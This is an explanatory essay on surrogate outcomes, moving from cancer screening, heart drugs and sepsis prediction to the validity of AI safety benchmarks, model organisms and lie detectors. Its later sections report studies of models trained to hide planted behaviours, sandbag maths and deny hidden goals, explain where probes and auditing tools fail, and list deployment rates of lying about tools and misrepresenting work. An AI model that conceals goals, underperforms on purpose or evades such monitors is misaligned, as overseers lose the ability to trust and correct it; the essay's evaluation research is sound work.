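NHS-Galleri enrolled 142,942 people in the UK aged 50 to 79 in a trial of a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Its primary outcome was a later one, the combined number of stage III and IV cancers. The test did not significantly reduce that number, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. But CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses* reports that stage IV diagnoses of 12 cancers chosen in advance fell by 22%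 in the second round of screening and 26% in the third.

These results can both be true. For example, without screening there might be 100 stage III cancers and 100 stage IV cancers. If the test catches 25 of the stage IV cancers at stage III and ten of the stage III cancers at stage II, stage IV cancers fall by 25%, but the combined total falls only from 200 to 190. In the University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, one of the trial's investigators called the stage IV reduction clinically meaningful because many cancers have a much worse outlook once they reach that stage.

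That is a good reason to hope for fewer deaths, but an earlier UK trial of ovarian cancer screening suggests caution. Usha Menon and colleagues reported in 2021 that one screening method had reduced stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter. After a median of 16 years, 0.58% of the women in that group had died of ovarian or a related cancer, compared with 0.61% of unscreened women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

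### What makes a surrogate valid

Interval and late-stage cancers are surrogate outcomes when researchers use them in place of deaths. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for them. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the final outcome either, and vice versa. Researchers usually check this with four conditions:

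1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the final outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, treated and untreated patients have the same risk of the final outcome.

The fourth condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the final outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. It means that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the surrogate. A correlation between the surrogate and the final outcome satisfies only the third condition.

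This confusion harmed heart patients in the 1980s. People who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Before the main comparison, the researchers gave each patient a drug and kept only the patients whose extra beats it suppressed, so they knew the treatment worked on the surrogate. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on the drug or switch to a placebo.

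Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The original correlation between extra heartbeats and death was real. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients without them. If the beats cause the difference, suppressing them should reduce the risk from 10% to 4%. If damaged heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the risk at 10%. If the drug also provokes dangerous rhythms, the risk rises above 10%. Records of untreated patients look the same in all three cases.

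Prentice's fourth condition is hard to confirm, because a trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment may have been too small to detect one. The condition is also specific to a treatment, so a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another. Marc Buyse and colleagues (2000) proposed comparing trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the final outcome most. This requires many trials that measured both.

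### Training against a benchmark

An AI benchmark can predict harm across models and still be a poor guide to whether training has made a model safer. Suppose researchers compare 40 models and find that those failing more than 10% of a benchmark's prompts cause harm in five of every million conversations, while the rest cause it in one. A buyer choosing between those models could reasonably use the benchmark. A developer then trains one of the worse models on similar prompts until its failure rate falls from 20% to 2%. Based on the correlation, harm should fall to one conversation in a million, but it might stay at five if the model has only learned to refuse requests worded like the benchmark's.

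The developer could apply Prentice's fourth condition by comparing the retrained model with models that fail 2% of the prompts without having had this training. If the retrained model causes more harm than those models, the benchmark is not a valid surrogate for this kind of training. But models differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would randomly assign users to the versions from before and after training. By the formula above, this test would need about 3 million conversations with each version to detect a fall in harm from five to one per million, and about 70 million to detect a fall from five to four. Even then, the developer would learn little if other safeguards prevented the harm in both groups.

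### When sepsis begins

An outcome can also occur too late for predicting it to be useful. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed software from the health-records company Epic to warn of it. The original Epic Sepsis Model repeatedly gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Researchers usually summarise its accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. A model no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

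Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) instead counted cases that met public-health surveillance criteria or had diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The model's AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With alerts set at a score of 6, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases (67%). It alerted staff during 18% of all stays, and only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's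 analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using a similar definition of sepsis. They kept the patients and the definition fixed and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
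|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that doctors suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from doctors who already suspected it. The surveillance criteria also count blood cultures and antibiotics as evidence of sepsis, so the same orders can affect both the model's score and the diagnosis, which is a form of criterion contamination.

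Earlier predictions are also harder because less information is available. When Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off from the time patients met the definition to the first sign of suspicion, the score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of its loss might have occurred even if it had not used doctors' orders.

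None of these studies directly measured how much of the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan researchers' comes from the definition, because none tested the original model on the same patients under both definitions. Three comparisons offer some evidence, since each changed mainly one thing.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Cut-off time for predictions | Original model, patients, definition | 0.47 to 0.87 |
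| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Health system | Original model, definition | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition of sepsis and its onset | Newer model, patients | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The second row comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which applied one definition of sepsis in four health systems. The third comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which applied three definitions to 198,494 hospital visits. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

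Epic's AUROC figures were 0.13 to 0.20 higher than the Michigan result. The AUROC moved by 0.09 when the definition of sepsis changed, by 0.19 when the health system changed, and by up to 0.40 when the timing cut-off changed. The definition probably explains less of the gap than timing does, and differences between hospitals could explain nearly all of it. This comparison is rough because the ranges can't be added together, and because Dutta and colleagues tested a different version of the model without using billing codes. The definition also affects timing, because it determines when sepsis begins and so which predictions come too late to count.

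An older study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), had a similar result. One author worked for Epic. The study used billing codes at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73, so returning to billing codes did not reproduce Epic's figures at other hospitals. The study set a threshold of 5, which the score typically reached seven hours after the patient's first lactate test.

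Even a clinical definition may date the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, a definition that researchers often use to train and test sepsis prediction models. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still give no warning before a good doctor would have started treatment.

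Accuracy is itself an early outcome, since hospitals buy sepsis models to save lives. Epic responded to the Kamran study by pointing to hospitals that had reported better patient outcomes with the same model, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* in Becker's Hospital Review. The evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients did not get antibiotics any faster. But in a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that with the alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial had only 598 patients, and the alerts also went to a pharmacist, whose involvement may explain some of the improvement.

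## Existing benchmarks and deliberately trained models as the criterion

An established benchmark is one of the quickest surrogate outcomes to use. A developer can run a new safety evaluation and a familiar benchmark on the same models, compute the correlation, and call the new evaluation validated if the correlation is high. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models that do worse on the benchmark cause more harm.
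2. Models that do worse on the new evaluation also do worse on the benchmark.
3. So models that do worse on the new evaluation cause more harm.

The developer has tested only premise 2. Premise 1 usually rests on the benchmark's reputation, because researchers have little data on the harm individual models cause. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true.

### How far a correlation carries over

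Call the correlation between the evaluation and the benchmark r₁, and the correlation between the benchmark and harm r₂. The correlation between the evaluation and harm can be as low as

r₁ × r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

and as high as the same expression with a plus sign. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51, so the correlation with harm could be anything from −0.02 to 1. The product is the part of the relationship that runs through the benchmark. The square root allows for whatever else links the evaluation to harm, in either direction, that the benchmark doesn't pick up.

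| Evaluation and benchmark | Benchmark and harm | Lowest possible correlation between evaluation and harm | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.58 |

The lower limit is positive only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. As the last row shows, even a near copy of the benchmark might be unrelated to harm if the benchmark is only weakly related to harm.

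A new evaluation can correlate with a benchmark that correlates with harm, yet have no correlation with harm itself. Suppose a benchmark gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. A model can look safe because it refuses or because it lacks the skill to finish. If willingness and skill are unrelated and contribute equally to the scores, and harm depends only on willingness, the benchmark correlates 0.71 with harm. A new evaluation that measures only skill also correlates 0.71 with the benchmark, but its correlation with harm is zero.

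### What benchmarks are good for

Despite this problem, benchmarks have advantages as criteria. They are fast, whereas a study of harm may need millions of conversations or years of incident reports. They also cost little to repeat, so other researchers can check the result.

Their scores can be very consistent too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) randomly split the items of several benchmarks in half and compared how the two halves ranked the models. After the usual adjustment for the shorter length of each half, the correlation was at least 0.96 for every benchmark with enough items to split this way. The choice of items therefore had little effect on the rankings. Each model was run only once per benchmark, so the results don't show how much a second run would have differed.

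A benchmark is also a sensible criterion when the claim is about measurement rather than harm. If two tests are supposed to measure the same thing but rank models differently, at least one of them isn't working as its designers intended. Agreement is weaker evidence because the tests may share a flaw, which was the worry about the close match between the Petri and WildChat rankings. Still, a developer who wants to replace a slow jailbreak test with a quick one mainly needs to know whether the quick one gives the same results.

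### Four tests of agent safety

Wang and colleagues studied the effects of treating different benchmarks as interchangeable measures of "safety". They ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 or 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What earns a good score | Models with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Read 571 records of agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
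| InjecAgent | Use tools whose output contains hidden malicious instructions | Not following the instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to 44 harmful tasks with several steps | Completing as little as possible | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Work in a simulated Slack workspace that contains hidden instructions | Not following the instructions | 5 |

Eighteen models had results on the first three benchmarks, which ranked them very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89 out of 1. But on R-Judge it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records, the worst result in the group. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the model's high score may come from its inability to complete the tasks.

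InjecAgent had a similar problem with the same model, which gave a usable output on only 116 of the 300 items. The model resisted the hidden instructions in 32% of those 116. Its score would be 12% if every unusable output counted as a successful attack, and 74% if every one counted as safe.

Wang and colleagues don't consider the disagreement a fault in any of the benchmarks, since recognising danger in a record is a different skill from refusing to cause it. But a new evaluation that agreed closely with AgentHarm would look valid to a team that used AgentHarm as its ground truth and poor to a team that used R-Judge.

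### Small panels of models

Across 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge was +0.02, so there was no evident trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising safe records. An earlier comparison of seven models had suggested one, with a correlation of −0.64.

Seven models are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A value of −0.64 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.94 to +0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from their 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. The result from all 18 models is also imprecise. It is compatible with true values from about −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer's models moved the estimate as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39, depending on the developer.

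Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side of zero would take about 100 models. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 100 models would provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. The need for so many models seriously limits any validation study that treats the model as the unit of analysis, and adding prompts doesn't help.

### Benchmarks against outside measures

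Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with three other tests. One measured success at 40 customer-service tasks, another put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and the third gave them 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak templates. The figures for the safety benchmarks are adjusted for general knowledge, measured as a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, two standard exams for language models. To make this adjustment, the researchers removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge predicted and correlated what was left.

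| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail or leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (share of safe records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The clearest result is the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, across 19 models. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that they measure something in common. It is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking was only +0.13.

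The +0.72 correlation is also uncertain. Resampling developers gave a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have included zero. Graders from OpenAI's model family scored both tests, so the two sets of scores could share errors. However, replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini lowered the correlation only to +0.67.

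The study was too small to distinguish a moderate relationship from none for most of the other safety-benchmark figures. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was about 0.62 or more.

General knowledge matters because it could make two unrelated safety tests agree. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues warned that apparent progress on safety can be progress in general capability. The newer results suggest that the direction of this effect depends on the outcome measured. More knowledgeable models were better at customer service but more likely to blackmail or leak. When Wang and colleagues extended the blackmail test to 40 models, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and it was +0.07 among the 19 new models alone. That change could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to conclude from one group of models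 that capable models are generally more dangerous or generally safer.

### How always answering "unsafe" gets a good score

Even within one benchmark, the choice of metric can change which models look good. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (positive predictive value) with recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all 301, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 301/571, or 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, which is higher than that of five of the 21 real models. In general, this strategy scores 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. If 80% of a benchmark's records were unsafe, it would score 0.89.

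F1 does not directly count correct "safe" labels, so very different models can get similar scores. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702, wrongly flagging only 3% of the safe records but catching little more than half of the unsafe ones. Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all the unsafe records by flagging almost everything, and the published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 0.5 that a program would get by always answering "unsafe".

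The metric also affects how closely the benchmark tracks general knowledge. R-Judge's F1 correlated with MMLU scores at +0.76, but specificity, the share of safe records that models recognised as safe, correlated at only +0.16. An evaluation that mostly measured general knowledge would therefore seem to agree with R-Judge if the researchers used F1, but not if they used specificity.

### One HarmBench score, several abilities

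HarmBench is an obvious candidate for the criterion because it is well known and still separates current models. HELM Safety includes three other sets of harmful prompts, but the average pass rate on each is 92% to 94%. If nearly every model passes nearly every item, there are almost no differences between models to check an evaluation against.

Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench mixes into one score the separate abilities to refuse direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The estimated abilities for direct and longer requests had a correlation of 0.79. The ability for copyright requests had a correlation of 0.60 with the ability for longer requests and only 0.45 with the ability for direct ones. Stewart and colleagues suspect that copyright results depend mostly on what a model memorised in training.

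This makes HarmBench a real example of the gap between the two premises. If the three abilities vary equally among models and the score weights them by their number of prompts, a new evaluation that measured only copyright refusals would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the overall HarmBench score. Its designers might present that as evidence that it detects dangerous models, although its correlation with refusing direct harmful requests would be 0.45.

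After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted held-out answers slightly better than one (log-loss of 0.278 versus 0.293), so copyright isn't the only problem. The improvement is small, and they don't claim it proves there are two distinct traits.

They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Among models with similar overall ability, the two developers' results differed on 13 of the 398 prompts. When the researchers matched models on each of the three abilities separately, the results differed on only one prompt. So models from two developers can have similar overall ability but different strengths across the three abilities, and a validation study might mistake that difference for an error in the new evaluation. All these results come from HELM's two LLM judges, and HarmBench's own classifier might give different results.

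### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can train risky models themselves instead of relying on another benchmark. These models, called model organisms, give evaluators positive cases whose hidden behaviour is known because the researchers trained it in. A laboratory checks a drug test in a similar way, by adding a known amount of the drug to a clean blood sample.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

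Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either with examples of good concealment alone or with an added penalty for confessing. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models. To check that the models had learned the behaviours, the researchers gave each one 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had an LLM judge score the replies. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

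Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as the auditor, questioning each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. On average, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

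The type of model organism also affected which tools looked useful. Some tools let the auditor inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with stronger concealment training. The best tool overall had the model continue fragments of raw text, using prompts written by a second language model. It reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its auditing tools only on the easiest group would choose tools that may be useless against a model that hides its behaviour better.

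Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group, if any, resembles a future model with a dangerous hidden goal. They also think their models may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged gradually, because narrow training leaves traces that are easy to read.

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know that the behaviour is there, but they don't know what other problems the model has. The original Llama had quirks that the researchers didn't remove. If an auditor finds one of those and misses the planted behaviour, the audit counts as a failure, even though it uncovered a real problem. This is a form of criterion deficiency, and it makes model organisms much better for measuring sensitivity to a particular behaviour than for counting false alarms.

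### Checking whether a model is lying

Ground truth is harder to establish when the evaluation is a lie detector. A common definition of a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Researchers can train a model to say that the sky is green, but the model might come to believe it, or might produce the words without any belief about whether they are true. In either case the model isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct.

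In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then made 13 of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained one set to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing. Another set deliberately underperformed on maths questions in English.

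To check the beliefs, they first discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Then, for some of the models, they tested whether the belief affected answers to unfamiliar questions that didn't ask about it. For example, when a user wrote that they had gone to the bakery, a model that believed the user was a woman translated this into French as "je suis allée", using the feminine form. The models acted on the planted gender in 60% of such questions for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

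Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect the lie by some other means, so they can only build test cases from lies that at least one method can already detect. They could not confirm that a model was lying if no method, including reading its written reasoning, revealed what it believed.

### Prompted and trained liars

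Instructing a model to lie is a much easier way to produce lies. Cooney and colleagues did this with trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and compared the results with those from their trained models. The figures below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
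|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe (reads activations during the answer) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe (reads activations when the model is asked if it lied) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions (analyses yes/no answers to 50 other questions) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors looked useful on prompted lies, but two were close to chance on trained ones. The Apollo probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, did worse on trained lies partly because its cut-off, set using ordinary conversations, didn't suit the trained models. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers.

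The kind of lie also affected the results. When the researchers prompted an untrained model to hide the user's gender, the Apollo and Unrelated Questions detectors did badly too. But the Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its later failure probably came from the training.

A fourth detector, an LLM judge that read the models' reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But the researchers had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, so the reference standard and this detector used the same evidence, a clear case of criterion contamination.

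Newer probes have done better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on seven of these model organisms plus one of their own. They asked each model about a particular hidden goal that it either had or didn't have. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender.

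These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it hadn't, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. They also tested a much simpler method, which was to ask the model if it had answered truthfully and measure how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their best-known probe design, so the elaborate probes may not have been necessary for these models.

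The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 for the remaining organism, which underperformed at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when merely asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But Cooney and colleagues had found strong evidence that this kind of model knew what it was doing while answering maths questions.

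Both findings could be correct if the model's belief depends on the context, in which case the training label is wrong for some conversations. But if researchers can relabel a case whenever their detector misses it, no result would count against the detector. They would need to decide what the model believes in each conversation without using the detector, and before seeing its score.

The eighth organism has a similar problem. Its makers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. With free users, it flagged 2% of denials of the same goal. Perhaps the model has no such goal in that setting, so its denials are honest, but an auditor who tested only the free version would still miss the behaviour.

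### Different kinds of deception

A detector that works on one kind of lie may not work on another, even when prompting produces both. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard probe on ten sets of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984 in a game where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 in a set where it had a reason to lie about facts it knew. Since 0.5 is chance, the probe tended to score the honest answers in that last set as more deceptive than the lies.

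One possible explanation comes from a conversation in which the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers think the probe may have reacted to the model stepping out of a role that called for lying.

They then trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure.

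| Probe | Mean AUROC over the ten sets |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. When they picked it on half of a set and tested it on the other half, the same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also created 16 new sets and decided in advance which probe should suit each one. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 sets but ranked in the top three on only eight. Choosing a probe for a particular kind of deception therefore seems to help, though less than the table suggests.

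The same study shows how misleading a single criterion can be. Probes trained and tested on conversations from the same set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Someone with only one of those sets could easily believe they had built a nearly perfect lie detector.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Evaluators want to catch bad behaviour that developers didn't intend or haven't disclosed. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly tested whether probes can do this. They asked six open-weight models developed in China 90 questions about politically sensitive subjects on which such models are known to make false statements. No researcher had planted this behaviour to test a detector. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

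This is encouraging, because the probes were trained mainly on artificial examples. But the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deception. The researchers counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as truthful, and left out the rest. A monitor in real use would have to handle evasive and half-true answers too. A probe could also score well partly by detecting a question's subject, if some questions drew mostly false answers and others mostly true ones.

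The labels also establish that an answer was false, but not that the model knew it was false. Some models gave a truthful answer on one attempt and a false one on another, which suggests that they had the information. But a model that learned the official account during training might sincerely repeat it.

Political censorship is only one kind of unplanted behaviour, and these models often say false things about well-documented events. If a model concealed a goal of its own, researchers might have no public record to check it against. Cooney and colleagues therefore distinguish two uses for lie detectors. They think a detector could plausibly help an auditor decide where to look, but that current methods are far from able to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95% probability".

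Even a detector that transferred perfectly would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare enough. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie and the Bird Labs probe kept its error rates, fewer than one in 20 of the denials it flagged would be lies.

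## Misbehaviour measured in deployment as the criterion

Benchmarks and model organisms both depend on researchers guessing how a model might go wrong. Once a model is in use, its developer can count how often it goes wrong with real users and treat that count as the criterion. The count comes too late for the release decision, so OpenAI has been trying to forecast it.

### Forecasting a release

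Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They started from users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how its successor, GPT-5.4, would behave.

1. They sampled user messages at random from the older model's traffic and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. They had the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
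3. An automated auditor searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet.
4. They fixed a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and counted how often the grader found it. This rate was the forecast.
5. After release, they applied the same grading prompts to the new model's real replies and compared the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

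Williams and colleagues made their GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set six weeks later, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an evaluation that OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the nine categories that both cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for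 84% of changes that large.

The simulation and Challenging Prompts differed on only five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right each time. If neither method were better, a split this one-sided would happen about one time in 16. Three of the five changes concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so Challenging Prompts could only predict no change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, Challenging Prompts was right in nine cases out of 14 and the simulation in eight.

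### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 category-model pairs. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply assumes GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2.

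The table shows some of those rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is the method at its best. Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly.

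But overall, the simulation did not predict better than the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases that occurred. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold and in three of the other nine. This gives the simulation some support, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and leaving out the stable categories is bound to make a forecast of no change look worse.

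The result depended on one category, fabricated facts. This scoring method gives more weight to common misbehaviours, and without that category the simulation would have come out ahead, though not by a convincing margin. The category also has one of the least reliable labels. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, OpenAI suspects that the software that removes personal details from conversations causes false positives in this category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the category's grader is known to have lower precision.

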